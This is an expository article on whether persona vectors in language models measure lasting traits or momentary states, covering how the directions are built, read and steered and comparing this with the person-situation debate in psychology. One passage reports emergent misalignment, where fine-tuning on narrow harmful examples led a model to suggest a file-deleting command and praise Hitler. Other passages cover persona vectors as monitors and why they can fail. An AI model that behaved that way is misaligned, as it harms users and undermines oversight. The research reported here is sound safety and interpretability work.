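# Do persona directions in language models capture stable dispositions or momentary states?

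## What a persona direction is, and what it would mean for one to be stable

A persona direction is a line in a language model's internal activation space along which researchers can measure a trait and push it up or down. The trait may be sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), humour, or a general malice that the literature calls "evil". Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as "persona vectors". Researchers now use these directions to detect shifts in a model's character during use, monitor its training, and filter harmful examples out of training data. In people, "character" implies something that lasts, though psychologists argued for decades over how consistently people behave across situations. It is similarly unclear whether a persona direction measures a model's lasting disposition or only what the model is doing at the moment of measurement.

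A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. We can picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Persona directions rest on the hypothesis that each time a model starts a given behavior, such as flattering or joking, the point moves in roughly the same direction.

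### Building, reading and steering

Researchers find a persona direction by making one model behave in two opposite ways and comparing the results. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original method. For each trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message). One prompt in each pair is written to elicit the trait and the other its opposite. The strong model also writes forty questions, half for building the direction and half for testing it. For "evil", one question is about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt, which gives about a thousand answers for the trait and another thousand for its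 opposite.

A judge, which is another language model, then removes unsuitable answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) has the judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and keeps only answers that pass on both. Kocielnik and colleagues skipped this step when they built a direction for risk-taking. They report that the average therefore included answers in which the model declined to play the part because an AI has no personal experiences. Their questions also asked about planning and deadlines, so the "cautious" answers were full of organisation and the "bold" ones of spontaneity. A direction contains whatever differs between the two sets of answers, including differences other than the intended trait.

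For each surviving answer, researchers record the residual stream at one chosen layer, usually around the middle of the model, and average it over the tokens of the answer. The persona direction is the difference between the two group means. In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, slightly simplified:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

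Here $D^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set that lack it, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over answer $x$. The formula has no term for time. Both sets come from the same model, which is instructed to play a part for the length of one answer, so the formula compares two temporary roles. The resulting direction may still track something lasting, but showing that requires separate evidence.

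A reading is the position of some new activation $h$ along the direction. Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the point to the line:

$$r = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use a rescaled version that is easier to interpret. With $\bar h^-$ for the mean of the answers that lack the trait,

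$$k = \frac{(h - \bar h^-)\cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

equals 0 at the centre of the trait-free answers and 1 at the centre of the trait-laden ones. The place of measurement matters too. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) takes readings both at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and as an average over the finished response. The average partly reflects the text the model has just produced, while the reading at the last prompt token can only reflect what the context has set up.

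Steering runs the operation in reverse. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the model's activations average (4, 5) over sycophantic answers and (1, 1) over candid ones. The persona direction is the difference, $v$ = (3, 4), which has length 5. The model then answers an ordinary question, with no instruction about flattery, and its activations average (2, 2). The plain reading is (2×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.8. The rescaled reading is $k$ = (1×3 + 1×4)/25 = 0.28, a little over a quarter of the way from candid to sycophantic. Later the user becomes upset, the activations average (3, 4), and $k$ rises to 0.72. Steering the first answer with $\alpha$ = 0.5 moves its average from (2, 2) to (3.5, 4), where $k$ is 0.78.

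The point (6, −1) is far from (2, 2), yet it also has $k$ = 0.28, because a reading keeps one number and discards everything else about the activation. Steering raises $k$ by exactly $\alpha$ whatever the model was doing before. This follows from arithmetic, but only an experiment can show whether the later layers turn the shift into more flattering text.

### The axis, the reading and the effect

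A persona direction can therefore be stable in three senses. The axis is stable if someone who repeated the extraction would find the same direction. The reading is stable if the model stays at one position along that direction. The effect is stable if pushing the model along the direction does the same thing in every context. Evidence for one kind of stability is not evidence for the others, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion.

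A persona direction can stay fixed while the readings along it change, as with an outdoor thermometer. Melting ice and boiling water fix 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, much as the two sets of answers fix 0 and 1 on a persona direction. The scale stays the same for years while the temperature rises and falls every day, so a fixed scale is no evidence that tomorrow will be as warm as today. But we can learn a lot about the local climate from a year of readings.

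Ma and colleagues treat the reading as a model's personality score. They locate the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt between the two poles, average over a set of questions, and convert the result to a score out of 100. This score changes less than questionnaire scores do when someone rewords the questions or changes the role-play set-up. That makes it a more reliable measure, but a reliable instrument can also measure a momentary state, as a thermometer does. Because the score is an average under a neutral prompt, it estimates a default level and leaves out the variation around it.

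Different directions can steer a model towards the same behaviour, so the axis is not unique. Researchers compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build steering directions for the same behaviours. The directions were distinct but steered about equally well on average. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small pushes, the change in the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation coordinate. A large model has many vectors $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$, and adding one of them to $v$ does not alter $\alpha J v$. In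 the toy example, suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Pushes along (3, 4) and (3, −4) then produce the same text, although the cosine between them is −0.28 and the ordinary answer's activation reads 2.8 along the first and −0.4 along the second.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested this on two small models and five traits, comparing contrastive directions with directions from a different statistical method. Cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their steering effects differed little in every case. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because it measured only the difference between the effects, which would also be small if both directions steered weakly. The proof still gives reason to doubt a direction that is validated by steering and then used for reading, since success at steering does not show that the model's own behaviour varies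 along that direction.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether steering changes a model's behaviour as well as its self-description. They steered four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from risk, then measured their questionnaire answers and their choices in two gambling tasks. They counted an effect only if it clearly exceeded that of random directions. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking personality had an effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire comparisons and in none of 40 behavioural ones. Directions built from a model's own choices in a task had an effect in all 16 behavioural comparisons, but their effect on the other gambling task was only 7% as large. The tasks involve single decisions, and only one of the nine methods follows the persona-vector recipe (without the judge), so the results don't show that persona directions in general fail to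 affect behaviour. They do show that steering that changes how a model describes itself won't necessarily change what it does.

The effect of steering also depends on how strongly the model already expresses the trait. Zeng and colleagues mapped 53 traits in two models and called a trait "natural" if the model already expressed it strongly and steering added little. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering clearly increased 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any of the positive examples for "evil", so the standard method produced no direction to steer with for that trait.

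### Who is the individual?

Psychologists measure consistency by scoring a group of people on a trait, such as talkativeness, in two situations and checking whether the most talkative people in one are also the most talkative in the other. This doesn't work for one person, who has no one to be ranked against. *Stick to your role!* (Kovač, Portelas et al., 2024) applies this method to language models and separates two questions: whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and whether Jack always values tradition more than he values benevolence. On the first question, the most stable of the 21 models tested, all now old, scored a correlation of 0.43 when it played 60 Tolkien characters across different conversation topics. On the second, it scored 0.84 when it played no character. These figures measure different things and need not agree, but someone could cite either as "the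 stability of the model's values".

The choice of individual is just as open for a persona direction. The individual could be a set of weights, and different weights do have lasting individual differences, at least in a modest sense. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as arousal and morality, five times each. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from individual models consistently rating particular words in their own way, beyond the views all models shared and any general tendency to rate high or low. They leave open whether these differences persist in richer contexts than a bare rating task. Readings are also hard to compare between models, because each model has its own activation space and a direction from one means nothing in another. Rescaling to $k$ helps only partly, because 0.28 is a position between one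 model's own extremes, and another model's extremes may be milder.

The individual could also be a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Comparing checkpoints is a bit like comparing a person at different ages, although a developer can run several checkpoints at once. Or the individual could be a persona, a character that the model plays on instruction. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measures how much of the variation in seven features of language comes from differences between personas and how much from the randomness of sampling. The personas' share averaged about half in Qwen3-4B but only 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her, where most of the apparent variety between characters was therefore noise.

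Finally, the individual could be a single conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have the mind if a language model had one. Among the established candidates, they favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs through one conversation, regardless of the hardware. They reason that at each new token the model uses stored internal results from all the earlier ones, so the moments of a conversation are linked by much more than the transcript. They add two candidates that depend on persona directions. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a single persona is active. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever it appears.

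These additions rest on three hypotheses, each about a different kind of stability. The gateway hypothesis is about the stability of a persona direction's effect. It holds that the direction is a switch that shapes behaviour in most or all contexts. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. One model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and afterwards said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the examples couldn't have taught the second behaviour directly, so the training must have strengthened something general that was already in the model. Their argument is persuasive for "evil", but the gambling results make it doubtful that the hypothesis holds for every direction named after a trait.

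The persona-space hypothesis is that persona directions combine into a space with few dimensions. Its support comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent roles. Across 275 roles, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin call this support promising but limited, since it comes from one study.

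The persona-regions hypothesis, which concerns readings, is that the space contains regions that the model tends to enter and resists leaving, each corresponding to a coherent character. Readings fluctuate from token to token within a region, which Beckmann and Butlin compare to a person's mood changing while the person stays the same. They find the best evidence for the region of the Assistant persona (the helpful character that a chat model plays by default), and some evidence for an "evil" region and for the region of "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious.

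They also ran two small experiments on a conversation that draws Qwen 3 32B into the Aura character. In the first, they held the model near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies, but did not intervene on the user's messages. Readings over the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that during those messages the direction represents the user rather than the model's own persona. In the second, they edited the stored activations of the model's earlier replies towards the Assistant, then asked it ten times who it was. The unedited model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model always described itself as a language model. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one conversation in one model. If the results hold more generally, a persona lasts through a conversation because the model keeps attending to its own earlier activations,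 and a reading can be interpreted only if one knows whose words it covers.

If we treat personas as the individuals, and define a persona as a region on the persona directions, then stability of readings becomes true by definition. When a model leaves the region, one individual has been replaced by another, so neither has behaved inconsistently. If the individual is instead the conversation, the same event is a change of character, and if it is the set of weights, the event is ordinary variation across situations. The weights are the natural choice for an auditor because they are what a developer releases, although every reading comes from a particular conversation.

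More speculatively, persona directions may capture something closer to temperament, which underlies personality. The weights would then resemble a genome, and a shift along a direction would change which stable personalities are likely to form, while each personality would still respond to situations in its own way. Similarly, twins with the same inborn leanings can both be decent people even though one of them cheats at poker. This idea rests on analogy, not experiment. If it is correct, a push along a direction could have unexpected results in an agent that runs long enough to settle into habits, even if the short-term effect is simple.

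### What the evidence could show

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, condense two psychological theories into one line: behaviour is a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise. Applied to the reading of individual $p$ in situation $X$, and allowing each individual its own way of responding, this becomes

$$r = \tau_p + s_p(X) + \varepsilon$$

The candidate answers differ over which term accounts for most of the variation in the reading. If a direction captures a trait in the strict sense, the level $\tau_p$ dominates and individuals keep the same order in every situation. If it captures a state, the reading depends mostly on the moment, and neither the individual nor the kind of situation predicts it well. If it captures an if-then profile, the regularity is in $s_p(X)$. *Micro-Discipline*, a paper on character formation, gives the example of someone who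 stays composed under routine pressure but reacts strongly to social rejection. This person's reactions vary across situations but are predictable within each kind of situation.

The remaining possibility is a default level with variation around it. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, a paper on measuring responses as intervals, reports that when psychologists sampled people's behaviour repeatedly in daily life, both the average and the spread of a person's states were stable characteristics of that person. The spread is large. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that differences between people make up only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary personality states. So large variation in a model's readings would not, by itself, show that the model has no dispositions.

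Suppose two models, A and B, each help with code twice and give personal advice twice, and we measure sycophancy ($k$) each time.

| What the direction captures | A, code | A, advice | B, code | B, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| State | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| If-then profile | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.2 |
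| Default level with variation | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2 |

In the bottom row, A is twice as sycophantic as B on average, but B's highest value exceeds A's lowest, so comparing a single reading from each model can rank them wrongly. Averaging fixes this problem, but it can't distinguish the state row from the if-then row. A and B each average 0.45 in both rows, even though the models in the state row have no lasting tendency and those in the if-then row have opposite and perfectly reliable habits. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs repeated readings within each kind of situation.

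## The dispute over whether people behave consistently

When psychologists began to measure character, they expected to find something like the top row of that table, where each individual holds the same position in every situation. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published influential studies of deceit and conscientiousness in schoolchildren in 1928. According to Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, they and their successors assumed that a child with more of a trait than other children would show more of it in nearly any setting. They found instead that the children's rank order changed considerably from one setting to the next. A year later, Theodore Newcomb studied how extraverted 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations, using daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table. He was shocked to find that behaviour in one situation correlated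 with behaviour in another at only about 0.14 on average.

### The personality coefficient

Walter Mischel reviewed this research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire trait scores and almost any measure of behaviour other than a second questionnaire. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, reproduces the passage and adds that Richard Nisbett raised the upper limit to 0.40 in 1980. Newcomb's figure is for a slightly different correlation, between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. Both kinds of correlation were low, and the later debate mostly treated them together.

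A correlation of 0.30 means that a straight-line prediction from one score accounts for 9% of the variance in the other (0.30 squared). It may be easier to think about pairs of people. Suppose Anna talks more than Ben at a party. If talkativeness follows a bell curve in both situations, the chance that she also talks more than he does in a seminar is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This comes to 54% for Newcomb's 0.14, 60% for 0.30 and 63% for 0.40, where a coin toss would give 50%.

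Psychologists describe such figures differently. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), writes that the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a government office. If the correlation is 0.40 or below, Fleeson is closer to the truth, at least for a party of more than a few people, because Anna has a 63% chance of staying ahead of Ben but has to stay ahead of everybody to come first again.

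Mischel's readers concluded from the low correlations that traits predict behaviour poorly, so situations must matter more than traits, and our everyday judgements of people's character must therefore be largely mistaken. Psychologists call this position situationism. Mischel says he meant instead that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place, but most personality psychologists took the book as an attack on their field.

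### Averaging over occasions

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should compare averages over many occasions rather than single occasions. Someone who calls a friend conscientious is describing how the friend generally behaves, and an average measures that much better than any single occasion does.

The arithmetic is simple. Treat behaviour on each occasion as a person's stable level plus a deviation, and assume that the deviations on different occasions are unrelated. Scale the total variance to 1. Two single occasions have only the stable level in common, so the variance of that level equals their correlation $r$, and the variance of the deviations is $1-r$. Averaging over $k$ occasions leaves the stable level alone and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$. The correlation between two such averages is therefore

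$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had known since early in the century. For $r$ = 0.30 and ten occasions, it gives 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Even Newcomb's 0.14 would rise to 0.80 if he compared the average over 25 situations with the average over 25 others.

Averaging does much less for someone who wants to know what will happen on one particular occasion. The correlation between an average of $k$ occasions and a single new one is $\sqrt{r \, r_k}$, which can never exceed $\sqrt{r}$. With $r$ = 0.30:

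| Occasions in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Knowing a person's average behavior exactly would still leave 70% of the variance in their behavior on the next occasion unexplained. That variance comes from deviations from the average, which averaging cancels out.

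Data from daily life fit this view. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984), 42 people reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 each. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. People who were more consistent than others across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across other pairs.

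The formula depends on which occasions are averaged. Ten seminars will give a good estimate of how Anna behaves in seminars, but any effect that seminars in particular have on her is present on all ten occasions, so averaging doesn't remove it. To estimate her general level, a researcher has to sample many kinds of situation, and the estimate will depend somewhat on the mix.

Epstein showed what he set out to show, and Mischel accepted that averages reveal real differences between people. But Mischel objected that averaging discards information about how each person's behavior varies. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) makes the point by comparison with meteorology. Climate averages correctly predict that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would never understand why the weather changes.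 Whether averages are enough depends on the purpose. An employer choosing among applicants mostly cares about how each one usually behaves, while someone deciding whether to trust a particular employee alone with the cash box tonight would rather have a prediction for that situation.

### Are situations any more powerful?

David Funder and Daniel Ozer challenged the next link in the chain in 1983. If situations matter more than traits, the effects of situations ought to be larger when both are on the same scale. They went back to some of the best-known experiments in social psychology, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and converted the results to correlations. W. W. Norton lists them:

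| What differed between conditions | What the experimenters measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Attitude change | −0.36 |
| Being in a hurry | Helping | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | 0.36 |

These effects are about as large as the upper limit that critics had set for the effects of personality, and the experiments are famous partly because their effects were large. In a later review of social psychology, the typical situational effect was 0.21, and about two-thirds of experiments fell between 0.06 and 0.36.

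The comparison is effective against anyone who considers Milgram's results important but a trait correlation of 0.40 negligible. It can't settle whether situations or traits matter more in general, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how drastic a change the experimenter makes, and the size of a trait correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Both correlations also leave most of the variance unexplained, since a correlation of 0.40 explains only 16% of it. Correlations of this size are to be expected if behaviour has many causes. When six independent causes contribute equally, each one correlates with the behaviour at $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, and no measure of a single cause can correlate more strongly.

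Defenders of traits also restate a correlation of 0.40 as a prediction that is right 70% of the time. That figure applies when the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no and each splits the group in half. If both follow bell curves, and we predict that someone above the median on one will be above the median on the other, we are right 63% of the time, the same as for Anna and Ben. Either accuracy is high enough to be useful in hiring but far too low for confidence about an individual.

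### If-then profiles

Mischel thought people could have a stable personality even if their behaviour correlated weakly between situations. If two situations mean different things to someone, we have no reason to expect the same behaviour in both, and a person who ignored the difference would be badly adapted. He and Yuichi Shoda proposed looking for stability in how a person's behaviour varies from one situation to another. For example, one man may reliably bully his subordinates and charm his superiors, while another does the reverse.

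Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright tested this at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers followed the children unobtrusively for six weeks and logged an average of 167 hours per child.

The researchers first had to decide what counts as a situation. Earlier studies had used places and activities, such as the playground or an arithmetic test. At the camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe other children and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." Most of these conditions concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult warned the child, an adult gave the child a time-out, a peer approached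 the child in a friendly way, and an adult praised the child.

They then converted each child's behaviour to a standard score within each situation, so that 0 meant average for the camp and 1 meant one standard deviation above average. This removes average differences between situations, such as teasing making nearly everybody more aggressive than praise does. The five scores form a child's profile. The researchers computed each profile twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two versions. A correlation ignores overall level, so being equally far above average in all five situations would not raise a child's correlation. If people had only a general level plus noise, the correlations should average zero.

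The correlations between each child's two profiles averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, all significantly above zero. One child, whose two profiles correlated at 0.89, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another child was most aggressive, compared with the rest of the camp, when a peer approached in a friendly way. When the researchers kept only the three unpleasant situations, the averages for verbal aggression and compliance hardly changed (0.48 and 0.45), but those for whining and friendly talk were no longer distinguishable from zero.

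So at least some of the variation that averaging discards is characteristic of the person. But the figures are modest and differ a lot by behaviour, and the sample was unusual because it consisted of children whose reactions to provocation had already worried adults. Mischel and Shoda add that profiles will look unstable if the researcher's categories of situation mean nothing to the people in the study. This is probably true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds unstable profiles can always blame the categories.

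A study of 63 students at Carleton College offers some support from a different population. It repeatedly measured their conscientiousness in classrooms, dormitories and the library, using behaviours that other students had picked as relevant. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. However, their if-then profiles had an average stability near 0.5, while the profiles of students who considered themselves inconsistent had almost no stability. Perhaps people consider themselves consistent because they repeat the same pattern of behaviour.

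Mischel and Shoda explain the patterns with a network of beliefs, expectations, feelings, goals and skills. A situation activates some of these, which activate or inhibit others, and behaviour follows. The connections stay constant across situations. For example, someone who is quick to expect rejection may be affectionate most evenings but furious when a partner seems distracted, even though the network is the same. Their computer simulations of such networks produced both stable differences in average behaviour and stable if-then profiles. This shows that one fixed system can generate both, but it doesn't show that people have such a system.

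Funder is sceptical of how far this approach can go. A profile is what remains after we subtract a person's general level of a behaviour, and such remainders are hard to measure well. He cites a study by Marc Fournier and colleagues in which general dispositions had a stability of around 0.80 and if-then profiles about 0.30, a number he notes is familiar from this dispute. The comparison is a little unfair, since each point of a profile rests on fewer observations than the overall average, and more observation would presumably raise the 0.30. He also worries that narrow profiles explain little. Suppose Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and at home gives way over dinner but not over money. Each further division improves our predictions, but eventually we are explaining her dominance in business meetings by a tendency to be dominant in business meetings. A broad trait lets us make riskier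 predictions. If we infer from someone's many friends that she is extraverted, we also expect her to like loud music, and could be wrong.

### Traits as distributions of states

William Fleeson thought both sides were right about different things. In his studies, participants carried a handheld computer for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each rating recorded a momentary state, and together the ratings gave a distribution of states for each participant on every trait.

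Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reports three such studies, each lasting two to three weeks. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as moods did. Yet people's averages in one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages in another.

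The Spearman-Brown formula shows that these findings are compatible. Suppose people report five times a day, or 35 times a week. If two single reports from the same person correlate at 0.20, two weekly averages will correlate at 7/7.8, or about 0.90. We should therefore expect averages to be almost perfectly stable even when behaviour is only weakly consistent from moment to moment, provided they cover enough moments.

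The 0.9 correlation may not be due to traits alone. People usually spend consecutive weeks in the same job with the same family and friends, and they chose some of these surroundings. A stable weekly average therefore reflects stable situations as well as a stable person. Moving everyone to a new city might lower the correlation considerably, and a study of ordinary life can't rule this out. Participants also rated themselves, so some of the stability may come from how each person tends to use a seven-point scale.

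Fleeson's account also treats stable differences in how much people's behavior varies, and in the shape of its distribution, as part of personality. How much people varied in extraversion partly reflected how strongly they reacted to relevant cues, such as the time of day and the number of other people present. An introvert and an extravert may both be lively at dinner and silent at breakfast, but one may vary much more than the other.

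Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this into Whole Trait Theory, which divides a trait into two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of states. The explanatory part is the goals, beliefs and ways of interpreting a situation that produce those states, much like the contents of Mischel and Shoda's network. The theory thus keeps traits as summaries of behaviour and gives situations a role in producing it. A summary can be accurate and stable without identifying the causes of the behaviour, which is one reason the two camps could argue for so long without addressing each other's claims.

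Situations also differ in how much they let personality show. Psychologists call a situation strong if it makes nearly everyone behave alike, as a red traffic light does, and weak if people are free to follow their own inclinations. In an extreme case from the summer camp, only one child all summer was physically aggressive just after being praised by an adult. Because the children hardly differed after praise, the researchers couldn't calculate profiles for physical aggression across all five situations.

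Situational strength can change a correlation without any change in the people. If talkativeness at parties has a variance of 4 between people, and random variation from one party to the next has a variance of 1, talkativeness at two parties will correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. In an examination hall almost everyone is silent, so the variance between people might be only 0.25. With the same random variation, the correlation between two examinations will be 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. Traits should therefore be easiest to see in situations of moderate pressure. For example, it is easier to tell nervous people from calm ones near a growling dog than in a house fire or near a sleeping kitten. A researcher who tests only extreme situations may wrongly conclude that everyone is the same.

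### Trait, state and error

Fleeson's distributions still mix two things. When someone rates their extraversion 6 at noon and 3 at four o'clock, they may have behaved differently, or they may have behaved the same and used the scale carelessly. Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, separates the two. It divides a score into much the same three parts as the earlier equation for readings: the stable level $\tau$, the real departure from that level on one occasion (here written $\sigma$) and measurement error $\varepsilon$. The share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people is the intraclass correlation:

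$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{\text{Var}(\tau) + \text{Var}(\sigma) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Under these assumptions, the ICC is also the expected correlation between behaviour on two single occasions, so it is the $r$ in the Spearman-Brown formula. Finding that 70% of the variance is within persons is therefore the same as finding that behaviour on two occasions correlates at 0.30. Neither figure implies that averages are unstable, although the first seems to favour situations and the second resembles Mischel's old coefficient.

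The ICC has both state and error variance in its denominator, and separating them takes at least two measurements on the same occasion. Suppose we split a questionnaire into two equivalent halves, each with a trait variance of 3, a state variance of 4 and an error variance of 3. The ICC is 0.30, but the halves correlate at (3+4)/10 = 0.70 when people fill them in at the same moment, because a change of state affects both. If the state variance is 0 and the error variance is 7, the ICC is still 0.30, but the halves also correlate at only 0.30. The ICC is therefore the same whether people change between occasions, as in the first case, or don't change at all but fill in a bad questionnaire, as in the second.

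This matters for a recent estimate already used in discussions of language models. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, whose subtitle begins "State Beats Trait", took three posts, each from a different community, from each of 1,667 Reddit users. They scored the posts in two ways on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. One method counted words with emotional or social meanings, and the other had the language model GPT-4o pick out psychological patterns. With both methods, GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires as though it had written the post. The average ICC was 0.26 with the first method and 0.28 with the second, which puts 72 to 74% of the variance within persons.

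Harry and Feng point out that this calculation did not remove measurement noise, so the 72 to 74% includes both state variation and error. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't be the main explanation, partly because the ICCs were nearly the same for all 26 dimensions and pure noise, they say, would have made them more variable. But with 1,667 users, chance would shift an ICC of this size by only about 0.016, so an equal amount of noise on every scale would produce equally uniform figures. They also cite differences between communities that fit what psychologists would expect. These differences are better evidence that some of the variation is real, but they don't show how much.

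A more serious problem is that the two methods barely agreed. Their scores for the same posts on the same dimension correlated at 0.06 on average. Two different posts by one user, scored by one method, resembled each other more than two scorings of a single post did. Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration, but shifting or stretching a scale has no effect on a correlation. They also report that the methods agreed well on the overall shape of a post's profile across the 26 dimensions, with an average correlation of 0.71, but that could happen simply because almost everybody scores higher on some dimensions than on others. A large part of the 72 to 74% is probably error, and some of the remaining "trait" share is probably a writing habit that only one method detects. The figure falls within the usual range for studies of daily life, but it would be unwise to rely on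 it as independent confirmation.

The same paper tested how language models respond to a user's state. Three models gave much the same answers whether the user's profile suggested panic or confidence. Scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, did change with the profile, but in opposite directions for different models.

Harry and Feng apply the three-part split to simulated populations, in which a language model plays thousands of people from written descriptions. They add a term for the identity that a situation brings out, since the same woman may act as an employee in a meeting and as a parent an hour later. They prove, under two assumptions, that descriptions which never change can't reproduce the way a particular person responds to a particular situation. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, because a fixed description could in principle list someone's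 if-then habits for the model to follow. In their test on Reddit data, characters with fixed descriptions behaved almost identically in every situation, far more so than real people. Choosing an identity to suit each situation brought the amount of variation closer to the human level on all five personality traits they tested. However, no system they tried captured more than a trace of which person varied in which way.

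### What psychologists agree on and what they still dispute

Nobody in the field now defends the extreme positions. Psychologists accept that behaviour in one situation weakly predicts behaviour in another, and that a person's average behaviour over weeks is highly stable. They also accept that trait scores predict important outcomes, including career success, marital satisfaction and length of life. Funder wrote in 2009 that serious scientific debate on the question had ended decades before.

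They still disagree about how to treat the variation around a person's average. Some consider it mostly noise and would collect more data to average it out. Mischel thought it held the most distinctive facts about a person. The camp study shows that the variation can't all be noise, but if-then profiles would need a record of predicting how people's lives turn out before they could rival broad traits. Funder asks for such a record and for an explanation of where the profiles come from.

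Fleeson wonders whether being highly variable is a sign of flexibility, incoherence or neither. A recent preprint, *Behavioral Variability as a Function of People, Situation, and Their Interaction*, examines whether variability is a general characteristic of a person or depends on the situation. According to its abstract, most earlier work treated differences in behaviour within a single kind of situation as mere error.

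The claim that people routinely overestimate the influence of character on behaviour and underestimate that of circumstances is also unsettled, though many introductory textbooks teach it as fact. Funder doubts it. He argues that if we always underestimated circumstances, we would keep being surprised by how easily small changes in them alter what people do. He thinks we are more often disappointed by the results of large efforts to change behaviour.

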